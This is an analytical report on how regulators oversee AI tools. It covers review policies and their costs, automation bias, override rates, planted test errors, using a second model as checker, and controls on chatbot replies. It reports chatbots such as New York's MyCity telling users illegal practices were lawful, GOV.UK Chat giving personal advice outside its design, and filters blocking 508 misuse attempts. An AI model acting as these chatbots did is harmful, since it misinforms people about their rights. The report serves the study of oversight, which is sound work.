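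The office could review everything, only the flags, or only the outputs with a confidence below 95%. It could also choose what to review by the consequences of a mistake. Technicians would then read every rejection, however confident the tool was, and every unflagged complaint in which a word search finds a term such as "eviction" or "violence". They would also read anything else below 95% and a random 300 of the remaining 6,600 outputs. Assume that the word search adds 500 high-confidence complaints, including 10 of the missed urgent cases and five that were being sent to the wrong team.

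| Policy | Reviews | False alarms left | Wrong team left | Urgent cases missed | Wrongful rejections left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 240 | 400 | 30 | 30 | €302,000 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 48 | 80 | 6 | 6 | €120,400 |
| Flags only | 600 | 48 | 400 | 30 | 30 | €296,000 |
| Low confidence | 2,500 | 56 | 132 | 18 | 14 | €162,200 |
| By consequence | 3,700 | 56 | 128 | 10 | 6 | €112,600 |

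Reviewing only the cases that the tool flags is hardly better than no review. It removes most of the false alarms, which are the least harmful errors, but can't find any urgent case that the tool missed. It is the natural policy for an office that thinks of AI as a source of warnings. It is defensible for the ASA, which can't read 60 million advertisements and would have found few of the bad ones without AI. A complaints office owes each consumer an answer, so unflagged cases matter more there.

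Reviewing low-confidence outputs catches more errors per hour than any other policy except reviewing flagged outputs. But half of the missed urgent cases are complaints that the tool classified with high confidence. Such errors are likely when consumers describe a danger in words absent from the tool's training data, or mention it in one line of a long letter about fees.

Reviewing everything leaves the fewest errors in this calculation, which assumes that technicians still catch 80% of errors when they read 10,000 complaints, 93% of which need no correction. If their attention flagged and they caught 60%, this policy would leave 280 errors, more than either of the two policies that use confidence scores would leave at 80%.

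The policy based on consequence is the cheapest here, but only by €7,800, and the result depends on the cost assigned to a missed urgent case. If each one costs more than about €7,000, reviewing everything is cheaper. An office that puts the cost much higher than that should either pay for full review or find a better way to identify urgent cases.

The random check would correct only two or three errors, which the table omits, but the office needs it to tell whether the error rate among the 6,600 complaints it decided not to read is still about 1%. But 300 is a small sample. If it contained three errors, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from 0.3% to 2.9%. The sample would also have only about a one in five chance of including any of the five urgent cases still hidden among the 6,600, so the office would have to combine several months of samples to learn much about those.

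### Can a right have a price?

Many lawyers would object to the whole calculation. When an office wrongly rejects a complaint, the person loses something they were entitled to, and it seems wrong to let that happen because a review costs €6. Some losses also have no sensible price. *Humans in the Loop* (2025), a report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, lists the harms that algorithms have done to people on public benefits, including ruined credit, lost independence, worse health and preventable death.

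Yet American courts have weighed similar factors for 50 years. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of George Eldridge, whose benefits stopped after a state agency concluded from medical reports that he was no longer disabled. He argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Court weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of error together with the probable value of a further safeguard, and the government's interest, including cost. These correspond closely to L, q × r and c. The Court decided that a hearing after the benefits stopped was enough. It said financial cost alone did not decide the question, but at some point the cost of a safeguard may outweigh its benefit.

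The case also shows how uncertain the inputs are. The parties disagreed about how often the agency's decisions were wrong. Of the decisions that people appealed after the agency had reconsidered them, 58.6% were reversed. Reversals made up 12.2% of all denials, or 3.3% if those made at the reconsideration stage are excluded. A review threshold of 3.75% falls between the last two figures, so the choice between them would determine whether a technician reviews the output. The Court treated such statistics as relevant but not decisive.

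The Court also judged the loss by the typical claimant, who would receive back pay after winning and might have other support in the meantime. Justice Brennan, dissenting, called this speculative. Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. An average value of L hides losses as severe as theirs. In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticises the Court more broadly for emphasising technique over the values that due process is meant to protect.

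A regulator can accept much of this objection by having a technician review every finding against a firm, every sanction and every rejection of a consumer's complaint, while keeping the formula for all other outputs. In the invented batch, reviewing the 400 high-confidence rejections costs only €2,400 and catches eight of the ten wrongful ones. The law may require such review anyway. *Artificial Intelligence and Procedural Due Process* (Garrett, 2025) reports that American judges have begun to enforce existing rights to a fair procedure where agencies use automated decisions.

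Without it, an automated system at Michigan's labour department accused nearly 40,000 applicants for benefits of fraud, and 93% of the accusations were wrong (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation as Due Process*). The formula would also have required review at that error rate, but only if somebody had measured the rate. A fixed rule protects people even when q is unknown, which is probably the best argument for having one.

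Extending the rule to every output would be a mistake. In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) argue that scrutiny should rise with the system's influence on the outcome, and that absolute rights, such as a right to opt out of automation, can hurt other claimants. If everyone could opt out of having software check a form for blank fields, the agency would have to run two systems and everyone would wait longer. Waiting harms claimants, and long waits can become common. American states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time before the pandemic, but the share fell below 60% during it. For outputs that don't get individual review, Martin and colleagues propose that people regularly check a random sample, which they call keeping a human "alongside the loop".

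One remaining difficulty with the fixed rule is that an office has to decide what counts as one adverse output. Indecopi fined BBVA over 243,527 calls, but the agency's staff had reviewed only a sample of them. At the invented €6 a call, checking all of them would have cost about €1.5 million, far more than the fine of about 1.5 million soles. The staff did examine the evidence for the finding, and requiring no more than that seems reasonable, as long as the fine allows for sampling error.

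Some of the worst outputs also don't look adverse. When the tool sends an urgent complaint to an ordinary team, it hasn't rejected the complaint or accused anyone, so a rule about adverse findings wouldn't apply, and the consumer waits in the wrong queue. If the tool also reported high confidence, and the office doesn't review everything, only the word search or the random check can bring that complaint to a technician in time.

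## What human review catches and misses

The review rule depends on the share of errors that technicians catch. For complaints sent to the wrong team, cutting that share from 80% to 40% would double the error rate at which a €6 review pays for itself, from 3.75% to 7.5%. These numbers are invented, because no consumer regulator appears to have published how many AI errors its technicians catch. Instead, offices tend to rely on an argument like this one:

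1. A technician sees every output that could harm somebody.
2. The technician has the source document and enough time to read it.
3. The technician judges the case independently of the AI.
4. The technician can overrule the AI.

Therefore, the AI's errors do not reach the public.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true, because a careful and independent technician can still be wrong. The two legally trained annotators who read French court decisions agreed on only two pairs in three. Review may still remove most of the errors, but only if the premises mostly hold in practice.

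### Errors that no technician sees

A technician who reviews only what the tool flags never sees what it misses. In the ASA's alcohol trial, the tool missed about a third of the advertisements with a possible problem.

Other errors are hard to see even when a technician reads every output. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany make lending or hiring decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory AI. They followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

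One likely reason human reviewers miss bias is that a single recommendation to refuse a loan can look sensible, and the bias appears only when somebody compares hundreds of them. Similarly, a technician who reads one complaint at a time wouldn't see that a tool rejected complaints from one region twice as often as similar complaints from elsewhere, so the office also has to compare rejection rates between groups.

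### The ASIC trial

A technician can check a flagged phrase in an advertisement in seconds, but checking a summary properly means reading the whole document, which the summary is supposed to make unnecessary.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, hired Amazon Web Services to test whether a language model could summarise public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. The test ran in January and February 2024 and used Llama2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. The model was prompted to find mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, with page numbers and context, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*.

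ASIC staff also summarised the submissions. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) reports that five ASIC employees then scored both sets of summaries without being told that AI had written some of them. The staff summaries scored 61 points out of 75 (81%) and the AI summaries 35 (47%). ASIC's own report, which Going Concern's *AI Sucks at Making Regulators’ Jobs Easier, For Now* quotes, gives the same scores and adds that the AI did worse on every criterion.

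The comparison probably covered very few submissions. The news report that Language Log quotes mentions five, while FST Media's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster* reports that an ASIC official told senators there were about 50. The assessors may have scored only a few of those 50, since a maximum of 75 points divides evenly among five submissions but not among 50.

Only some of the AI's faults were obvious. interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good at* reproduces the assessors' comments. Anybody can see that a summary is "wordy and pointless", as one assessor put it. But one summary left out much of what a submission said about ASIC, including text under the heading "corporate regulator", and another wrongly presented legal professional privilege as a conflict of interest. A technician who read only those summaries might not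 have suspected either error. The draft AWS report found misleading information in some of the summaries, although Joe Longo, ASIC's chair, told senators that the AI's summary "wasn't misleading, but it was bland".

The assessors generally agreed that the AI's output could create more work, because someone would have to check its facts or because the original presented the information better. ASIC then ended the experiment, according to IDM's *ASIC calls a halt to GenAI test*.

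The 47% is a poor guide to what a current model would score. The team spent only one week improving the model and its prompts, and ASIC expected later models to do better. Three of the five assessors also said they had suspected an AI trial, although they said so only after learning about the AI. The trial compared AI working alone with staff working alone, so it did not measure how well staff correct an AI draft.

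Later evidence is mixed. *Green summarisation*, a page from Defra, the UK's environment department, reports that earlier trials showed language models produce high-quality summaries, but it gives a general verdict rather than a score. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models dating from shortly before the ASIC trial or after it. When they compared AI summaries directly with human-written ones, the AI summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing an overly broad generalisation. In a complaint, such an error might turn "the bank ignored two of my letters" into "the bank ignores letters". No regulator appears to have repeated ASIC's blind comparison using a model from 2026.

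### Automation bias and selective adherence

People who have the source and enough time may still let the AI's answer influence their own. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a wrong suggestion because it comes from a machine. Selective adherence is the tendency to accept advice when it fits one's existing views.

Three experiments in the Netherlands tested for these biases in public decisions. In the first, 605 participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the experiment found no automation bias.

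The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert made no significant difference. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither bias. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the scandal may have made civil servants more careful.

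These results are more reassuring about how people treat advice from machines than about human review in general, because the experiments measured whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. If people defer too much to both, the comparison would show no automation bias, even though they would still accept wrong advice.

*'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with Dutch police officers and a realistic mock system for predictive policing, found a pattern similar to selective adherence. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Experienced staff can therefore correct some bad advice, but they may also reject good advice that conflicts with their prejudices. For example, a technician who regards long letters written with AI as a waste of time may readily accept a tool's suggestion to reject one, but look much harder at a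 suggestion to uphold it.

Explanations had no effect on the officers' trust, so a regulator shouldn't assume that adding a paragraph of reasons to each output makes the review more independent. A quotation from the contract is more useful because the technician can compare it with the page.

Experiments with language models have found larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to receive either six sound recommendations or three sound ones and three with deliberately inserted errors. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% for the first group and 73.3% for the second, a difference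 of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval about 7 to 21).

If the whole difference came from the three faulty cases, the errors lowered the doctors' scores on those cases by about 28 points. That is a large effect for trained professionals, but they were far from blindly following the recommendations. The study is small, and diagnosing a patient differs from checking a reply about bank fees. Still, its design would suit a regulator well because the researchers knew exactly which recommendations were wrong.

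Reviewers may not notice that the AI has influenced them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a language model's suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster. If an office asks technicians whether they feel sure of their reviews, they could therefore report more confidence even as their reviews become less independent.

The most direct remedy is to have technicians record their own answer before they see the AI's. This takes as long as doing the job without AI, so an office might reserve it for sanctions, rejected complaints and a random sample of other cases.

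### The power to overrule

An office's procedures can discourage technicians from disagreeing with the AI, even though nearly every office can say they are free to do so. For example, technicians may be able to approve an output with one click but need a written reason and a supervisor's agreement to reject it. If the office also expects 30 cases an hour, each rejection puts the technician behind schedule.

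Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty tools seem legitimate. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a tool.

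His conclusion about people's abilities probably doesn't hold for every task a consumer regulator has. A technician can easily see that an advertisement for alcohol-free beer doesn't state its strength. But the experiments' results vary by task and participant, which is a good reason to demand evidence from each office. A reviewer who approves everything may also not legally count as a human decision-maker.

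### What a 1% override rate means

The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that technicians change or reject. It is often the easiest figure to get because software can record it automatically. If technicians review 10,000 outputs and change or reject 100, the override rate is 1%. The table shows three invented situations that would produce this rate.

| Situation | Tool's errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs overruled | Wrong outputs after review |
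|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, careful technicians | 125 | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Poor tool, inattentive technicians | 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 1,900 |
| Perfect tool, confused technicians | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A manager who sees only the 1% can't tell these situations apart. In symbols, if the tool is wrong with probability q, technicians catch a share r of its errors, and they wrongly overrule a share s of its correct outputs, then:

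override rate = q × r + (1 − q) × s

This is one equation with three unknowns. A second technician can check how many of the 100 overrides were mistaken. This check distinguishes confused technicians from the others, but not careful technicians from inattentive ones.

Staff can solve this problem by putting outputs they know to be wrong into the normal queue and counting how many the technicians catch. If technicians catch 80 of 100 planted errors, r is about 80%, and the tool's real error rate is about 1% ÷ 0.8 = 1.25%, assuming the overrides were justified. If they catch only five, r is about 5% and the error rate is about 1% ÷ 0.05 = 20%.

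The second estimate is much less precise. With five catches in 100, the 95% interval for r is about 2% to 11%, so the tool's error rate could be between 9% and 46%. Even without a precise figure, the office can tell that its review has failed.

Errors planted to test technicians must resemble the tool's real ones. If staff plant absurd mistakes, such as a reply in the wrong language, technicians will catch nearly all of them and the measured catch rate will be too high. Staff can instead reuse past errors or delete a clause from an approved contract. The queue also needs planted items that are correct, because a technician who rejected everything would catch every error. The software has to block planted replies from going out, or real consumers could receive false information.

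Airports use a similar method, in which X-ray machines add images of weapons to pictures of real luggage. This also helps keep screeners alert, because people tend to overlook things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for objects in cluttered pictures. The participants missed 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Technicians who read AI outputs may behave similarly, in which case they would miss a larger share of the errors as the tool improved. Planting 100 errors among 10,000 outputs that already contain 125 raises the error rate only from 1.25% to about 2.2%, so the test should still be fairly realistic.

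### Second reviews and time per case

Planted errors measure only how well technicians catch the kinds of errors that somebody thought to plant. To estimate how many other errors technicians miss, a regulator can have a second technician review a random sample without seeing the AI's output or the first technician's decision. Suppose that in 1,000 outputs the first technician finds 40 errors and the second finds 45, with 30 found by both. The first technician therefore caught two-thirds of the errors that the second found. If the first technician also caught two-thirds of the errors that the second missed, then the 40 errors are two-thirds of the total, which is 60. Together the technicians found 55, so both missed about five.

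Ecologists use this calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that one technician's misses are unrelated to the other's. If both overlook the same difficult clause, the estimate is too low. If both misunderstood the rule in training, neither will find any errors of that kind.

Time per case is a cruder check. At 240 words a minute, a 2,400-word complaint takes ten minutes to read, so a technician who approves the AI's summary after 40 seconds can't have read the whole complaint. A longer time proves little, since the technician may have been on the phone, but the software can also record whether anybody opened the source document.

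Override rates become more useful when the office assigns cases at random and compares technicians. Suppose each technician handles 2,000 cases, and most overrule the tool about 20 times but one overrules it only twice. The probability of a count that low by chance is less than one in a million, so the technician is probably applying a different standard or not reading the cases. The office shouldn't turn the average into a target, because technicians could meet it by overruling outputs at random.

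### A second model as checker

Planting errors and reviewing cases twice take a lot of staff time, so an office may be tempted to have a second AI check the first. Dunivin, Noori and colleagues tested a version of this in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026). They used emails from the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software projects. The emails discussed whether new projects were succeeding. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, read 3,149 of them, labelled each for six kinds of argument, such as one about the quality of a project's mentors, and gave a short reason for every label.

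The model had done well on 120 emails that two experts had labelled, with F1 scores between 0.74 and 1.00. One of the researchers then checked 60 positive labels of each kind from the full set. Between 8% and 53% were wrong, depending on the kind of label. Some didn't fit the definition, for instance because the writer had only mentioned being a mentor. In others, the writer was debating whether a criterion should matter, rather than applying it to a project.

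For the four kinds of argument with the worst results, the researchers had GPT-4o recheck each positive label, using the email, the definition and the first reason. They described the two common mistakes in the new prompt and told the model to reject a label only if none of the reasons for it was valid, because it had tended to reject a label when just one reason was bad. The recheck caught 58% to 84% of the wrong labels, and 79% to 100% of its rejections were justified.

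The published percentages are consistent with the following counts:

| Kind of argument | Wrong labels among 60 | Wrong labels rejected | Correct labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural alignment | 16 | 12 | 3 |
| Mentor engagement | 32 | 27 | 7 |
| Policy compliance | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Technical and market | 28 | 21 | 2 |
| Total | 88 | 67 | 12 |

The second reading removed about 76% of the wrong labels and 8% of the correct ones. For mentor engagement, it raised the share of correct labels from 47% to 81% but also removed a quarter of the correct ones. F1 for the whole process rose by 0.04 to 0.25.

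These results are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers tested the second reading on the same 240 labels they had used to identify the common mistakes. They also used a new random sample of 150 emails, but there the second reading reduced the number of mentor labels only from seven to five, so the estimate of improvement relies heavily on the earlier labels. The person who checked the labels could see the model's reasons, which Dunivin and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced the judgements.

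The second reading also can't find anything the first missed, because it covers only positive labels. This left little to reread, since only 15% of the first model's decisions were positive. A regulator that applied it to flagged advertisements could raise precision but never recall. Dunivin and colleagues suggest checking a sample of negative labels and, if many are wrong, having the model reread those as well.

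### Errors that two models share

A second model is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a tool gets 500 of 10,000 outputs wrong and a second model catches 76% of errors, the rate in the Apache test. If it catches every kind of error equally well, 120 errors remain. But if half of the errors come from a rule that both models misread, the second model misses those 250 and catches 76% of the others, so 310 remain.

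Buying the second model from a different company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were especially similar, even when different companies had built them.

A report that two models agree on 99% of outputs is as ambiguous as a 1% override rate. The office can test the second model with the same planted errors, and it should include errors that the first model actually made. The check is more independent if the second model uses different evidence, for example by comparing a reply with the customer's bill when the first model saw only the complaint.

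### ComReg's ban on checking AI with AI

Ireland's Commission for Communications Regulation (ComReg) has taken a stricter line on AI in disputes between customers and telecoms or postal companies. ComReg (2026) announced its guidance on 8 October, and the guidance is dated 6 October, according to Legal 500's *ComReg Publishes Guidance On The Use Of AI In End-user Dispute Resolution* (2026). Parties must disclose that they used AI and remain responsible for everything they submit. They must also check AI-generated content against authoritative sources, without using any AI tool to do so.

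The penalties for failing to verify material are mild. Legal 500 reports that the party may have to correct the material, and may delay the process and lose credibility.

Ireland's Court of Appeal issued similar guidelines in 2026, in *Guerin v Doherty*. The appellant had used AI to prepare submissions that cited nonexistent cases, and the other side's lawyers wasted time looking for them. The court now expects parties to verify their authorities and disclose any use of AI in their research, but the guidelines listed in Mondaq's *Apparent Obligation On Litigation Parties To Disclose Use Of AI* don't forbid using AI to verify authorities.

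ComReg's rule is easy to defend for facts with an obvious source. Suppose a company's AI writes that a contract allowed a price increase of 3% in April. A person can check the contract, but a second chatbot given only the company's letter might approve the claim because it sounds plausible. The rule is harder to defend where AI would add to a human check. A second model might flag a contradiction between page 4 and page 90 of a submission that a tired employee could miss. ComReg could have allowed this and still required a person to confirm every fact at the source. ComReg may also struggle to detect violations, because a party that checked its letter with a chatbot can say that a person did it.

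The duties apply only to the parties to a dispute, so the ban doesn't stop ComReg from checking its own AI with a second model. A regulator could adopt a narrower ban for its own staff, letting a second model send outputs to a technician but not reject or correct them by itself. In the Apache test, a person would then have had to read 79 of the 240 labels and could have kept the 12 that were correct, but 21 wrong labels would have passed unread.

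## Controls on automated replies

An automated reply reaches the consumer or firm before anyone at the office reads it, so a technician cannot correct it first, as they can with a draft. The office therefore has to decide in advance which messages it may send automatically and how it will find and correct the wrong ones.

### Four kinds of message

An acknowledgement confirms that something has arrived and gives it a reference number. General information is the same for everyone who asks, such as how long a bank has to answer a complaint. An answer about a person's own case applies a rule to their facts, for example to say whether a fee on their account was lawful. A decision or charge changes somebody's legal position, such as when the office closes a complaint or formally accuses a firm of breaking a rule.

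Controls should tighten from acknowledgements to decisions because mistakes become more likely and harder to undo. An acknowledgement needs only a date and a number, while a decision needs the whole file and the law that applied at the time. Readers can check general information on the regulator's website. But if the regulator wrongly tells a consumer that a fee was lawful, the consumer has little reason to ask anyone else and may miss a deadline, and the decision stands until they appeal.

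| Message | A typical mistake | Who releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Wrong reference number | Software, from a fixed text |
| General information | An exception left out | Software, within tested topics |
| Answer about the person's own case | A lawful claim talked down | A technician, except for facts copied from a record, such as "under review" |
| Decision or charge | A valid complaint closed, or the wrong firm accused | A named official, every time |

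In practice, one kind of automated reply can turn into another. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a UK body that helps people on low incomes with tax, tested the government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, in May 2026. In one question, the tester claimed to have a pension of £33,000 and asked whether they had to repay the winter fuel payment, a contribution to heating bills. The Government Digital Service, which built the chatbot, designed it to give information and not advice, but it answered "No" to this question about one person's case. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) explains that this answer is right only if the pension is the person's sole income, because people with a total income above £35,000 have to repay. An acknowledgement can change type in the same way if it adds "You do not need to do anything else."

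### The Banco de Portugal's information requests

The slides Rosalino showed in May 2021 give three dates, from the second quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2021, for the project to classify and answer information requests automatically, but not what was due on each. The bank does not appear to have published any evaluation of the project beyond the 70% accuracy figure. It also does not appear to have announced that Alya, which gives staff proposed replies, sends any by itself.

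The plan for automatic answers seems to have become a drafting aid, at least for requests that customers submit by form. That was prudent, because if the 70% figure held for whole replies, sending them unchecked would misinform three customers in ten. The bank's fully automated answers come from its website chatbot, which gives general information. This is the right type of answer to automate first, but the bank has not published an error rate for the chatbot either.

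### Charges drafted by software in Colombia

In July 2026, Colombia's ministry of information and communications technologies, MinTIC, announced six systems that use generative AI, automation and data analysis (Gonzalez, 2026, *MinTIC transforma la gestión pública con seis modelos de Inteligencia Artificial*). One classifies citizens' petitions, complaints and reports of wrongdoing, and chatbots answer common questions around the clock. The ministry estimates that classifying and processing a request could take 10 to 15 minutes from its arrival.

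MinTIC's *Informe de Seguimiento a la gestión realizada en la atención de PQRSD* (2026) counts 15,276 requests in ten categories in the first half of the year. Staff answered 97% of the ordinary petitions within the legal time limit, so speed may not have been the main problem. Because ordinary petitions make up 71% of all requests, overall accuracy would be a poor measure of the classifier, as it was for the CFPB's complaints. The 1,261 requests in the category "not within our competence" deserve the closest attention, since a mistake there could turn away somebody the ministry ought to help. MinTIC has published no error rate for the classifier.

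El Español's *Colombia impulsa la IA en la Administración para automatizar trámites* reports that another system drafts charges against telecom operators and notifies them. A charge opens a case that the operator has to answer, but it is not a finding. Noticias Caracol's *MinTIC investiga a operadores por presunto incumplimiento del bloqueo de señales* reports that the possible penalties in an investigation of phone signals in prisons included fines of up to 15,000 monthly minimum wages, suspension and loss of a licence. It is not known whether software drafted any of those charges.

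The ministry names "human supervision" among its design principles, but it does not appear to have published who approves a charge before it goes out, or whether that official reads the evidence or only the draft. An official in the ministry's Subdirectorate of Administrative Investigations probably signs the charge, since inspection reports that contain findings go there. A signature would not show that the official had reviewed the charge, because software can add signatures in bulk.

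The ministry's internal auditors looked at the same directorate that month. MinTIC's *Informe Final Auditoría Interna de Efectividad* (2026) judged nine of 13 earlier improvement plans ineffective. In a sample of 26 inspections from 2025, 15 of the reports took about six to nine months to appear, and a tool that drafts charges can't start until the report exists. Seven of 15 case files lacked documents. Three of these had no defence from the firm, no order on evidence and no decision, and the other four had no certificate that the decision was final. The subdirectorate replied that some decisions were recent and that staff were still updating the files.

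Gaps like these matter for another system, which sends operators around 1,800 messages a day to collect money they owe. If it also pursues fines, it must check whether each fine is final, which it could not have done from four of those files. Even a hypothetical error rate of 1% would mean 18 wrong demands a day.

The future of the six systems is unclear. Caracol Radio's *MinTIC presenta su Plan TIC 2026-2030* (2026) describes a new minister's plan, which includes AI for the public sector and a national roadmap within 100 days, but does not mention the systems.

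### How classification and reply errors add up

A system that first classifies a message and then answers it can make an error at either step. As an illustration, suppose it picks the right category for 92% of messages and, when the category is right, writes a correct reply 95% of the time. Then 0.92 × 0.95 = 87.4% of replies are correct and 12.6% are wrong, although each step looks good by itself.

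The multiplication works even if the two kinds of error are related, because the 95% refers only to messages in the right category. It assumes that a wrong category always leads to a wrong reply, which is slightly pessimistic, since a complaint about a debit card may get a usable answer from the credit card team's text.

The office could instead send only the replies in which the system is most confident. Suppose those are 60% of the total, the system picks the right category for 98% of them, and 99% of the replies in the right category are correct. The share of sent replies that are wrong then falls to 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 3%.

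| Of 10,000 messages | Send everything | Send the confident 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Sent without review | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Wrong replies among them | 1,260 | 179 |
| Held for a technician | 0 | 4,000 |
| Wrong drafts among those held | 0 | 1,081 |

Most of the errors are now in the drafts sent to technicians, 27% of which are wrong. If technicians catch 80% of these, 216 still reach the public, bringing the total to 395 wrong replies, or about 4% of all replies. An office that reports only the 3% error rate for replies sent without review omits more than half of the wrong replies the public receives.

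Whether 179 unread mistakes are tolerable depends on what the mistakes are. An apology is enough for a wrong reference number. But if 20 people with valid complaints are told they have none, the 60% of cases where the system was confident should not have been automated, however accurate the replies were on average.

### Before a reply goes out

The tightest control is an approved template. A lawyer writes the message once and software fills in the blanks from the office's records, so the only errors the system can make are choosing the wrong template and inserting a wrong value. Copying dates and amounts from the database without passing them through a language model prevents many of the wrong values. Templates help much less with the 8% of messages put in the wrong category, because a correctly filled-in version of the wrong template still addresses the wrong problem.

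No office can write a template for every question, so chatbots generally compose their answers. The usual safeguard is to tie each answer to a source. GOV.UK Chat searches the government's published guidance for sections that match the meaning of the question, then passes them to a language model with instructions to answer only from those sections and to cite them. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the team also filters out unsuitable pages and ranks more current pages higher.

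Restricting the sources keeps out errors from elsewhere. Rees's *UK tax authority plans digital ambassadors to counter AI misinformation* describes how an error about value-added tax deadlines on one website spread to copies, then to social media and finally into AI-generated summaries. But a model can work from the right page and still leave out the condition that matters. In the winter fuel case, the chatbot's opening sentence said "No", and only afterwards did it link to the correct guidance and suggest checking the income limit. LITRG also asked whether somebody who gives a house to their sister would owe capital gains tax. The chatbot said no tax would arise and did not explain that the rules generally treat such a gift as a disposal at market value. GDS gives separate scores for whether an answer follows its source and whether it is complete, and a regulator should do the same.

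GOV.UK Chat first classifies the message, for instance as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that guidance can answer. One filter stops inappropriate questions before the model writes anything, and another checks the answer. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), people made 508 attempts to trick the system into a harmful response during two public pilots, and the filters stopped all of them.

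That is a good result against deliberate misuse, but it is little evidence of how a system handles honest questions, which New York City's MyCity chatbot answered wrongly. The city launched it in autumn 2023 to explain rules to business owners. Journalists found that it told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, told businesses they could refuse cash and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, all of which is illegal there. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city later added warnings and seemed to narrow the questions the bot would answer. A financial regulator might block questions about whether to accept a settlement offer or whether a time limit has expired, and send any message that mentions danger or eviction straight to a person. The filter still has to recognise the topic, and the question about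 the heating payment got past a system whose designers had ruled out advice.

A system can decline to answer when its confidence is low. GOV.UK Chat originally failed to answer some questions because of how people phrased them. GDS had it ask for clarification, and it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. GDS puts the accuracy of the chatbot's answers at 90%, up from 76% in its earliest benchmark. If the 90% applies to the answers it gives, then of every 100 questions within scope, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate or incomplete one and 12 get none.

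Specialists and automated tools together judge the answers behind GDS's 90% accuracy figure, and they count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published guidance. Many of the failed answers covered only part of the question, so fewer than 9 in 100 may have been plainly false. The figure is also an average across all topics, and LITRG's smaller test suggested lower accuracy on tax. A regulator whose tool had the same average accuracy could not infer that it would do as well on complaints about mortgages. GDS does not say whether the figure comes from the 1,338 questions it reviewed in the second pilot. If it does, the 95% interval would be 88.3% to 91.5%.

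Britain's Open Data Institute has released CitizenQuery-UK, a set of questions for testing language models on government information. Its researchers conclude that public bodies should test such tools rigorously before use, define their limits and admit that the tools make mistakes. A regulator would need its own set of questions, with reference answers from its lawyers.

In the last step before sending, the office releases the system one message type at a time. At first the system only drafts replies, and staff write their own without seeing the drafts, so that the office can compare the two. Acknowledgements can go out automatically after a short check, followed by general information on one topic, such as how to complain about a bank. If 300 randomly chosen drafts on that topic contain no serious errors, then by the rule of three the rate of serious errors is probably below 1%. The office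 must repeat the test for the next topic.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) also released its chatbot in stages, by audience. Its paper *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes three internal phases, in which colleagues tried to break the system, followed by a test with a dozen users and then an invitation to 1,000. According to ENTER.CO's *Así funcionará ConTIGO Digital, el experimento de IA en servicios de telecomunicaciones*, Colombia's telecoms regulator allowed the operator Tigo to test an AI telephone service for 12 months from June 2026, starting with one group of customers. The UK tax authority plans a more cautious approach for harder messages, in which a tool would compare claims made online with official advice and draft a response that a person would have to review and sign off.

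### After a reply has gone out

Staff will miss mistakes in automated replies unless they look for them. GDS runs automated monitoring that flags possible safety and quality problems for people to review. This is useful but misses problems it was not built to detect, so a regulator also needs technicians to check a random sample of each type of message without knowing the system's confidence score.

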